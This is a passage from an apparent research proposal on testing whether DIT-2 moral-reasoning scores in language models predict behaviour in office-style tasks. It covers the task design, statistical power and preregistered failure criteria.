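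The behavioural tasks should not look like a moral test. A model might work through an office inbox in which a manager wants a report to leave out a safety problem, or enter figures when a bonus depends on entering a false one. The program would record what the model did, so no judge would be needed. A trial run should first confirm that models differ enough on these tasks, because they differed too little on the advice task in the study by Jung and colleagues. The researchers would also measure general ability, since a more capable model might do better on both the DIT and the office tasks for reasons unrelated to moral reasoning.

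With 60 independent models, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35 between P-scores and behaviour. The real chance would be lower because models are related. Sixty models are also too few for a detailed test of measurement invariance across the DIT-2's 60 items. Researchers could instead average each respondent's ratings for each schema within each story, which gives 15 averages, and test whether these correlate differently in people and models. This test would detect only large differences.

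Researchers should decide in advance which results would count as failure. Sühr and colleagues take this rule from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who held that a good test of a theory puts it in "grave danger" of being shown wrong. For example, researchers could agree to stop treating the P-score as a measure of principled reasoning in models if its correlation with behaviour is below 0.2, or if plain wording lowers models' scores by 10 points more than people's.
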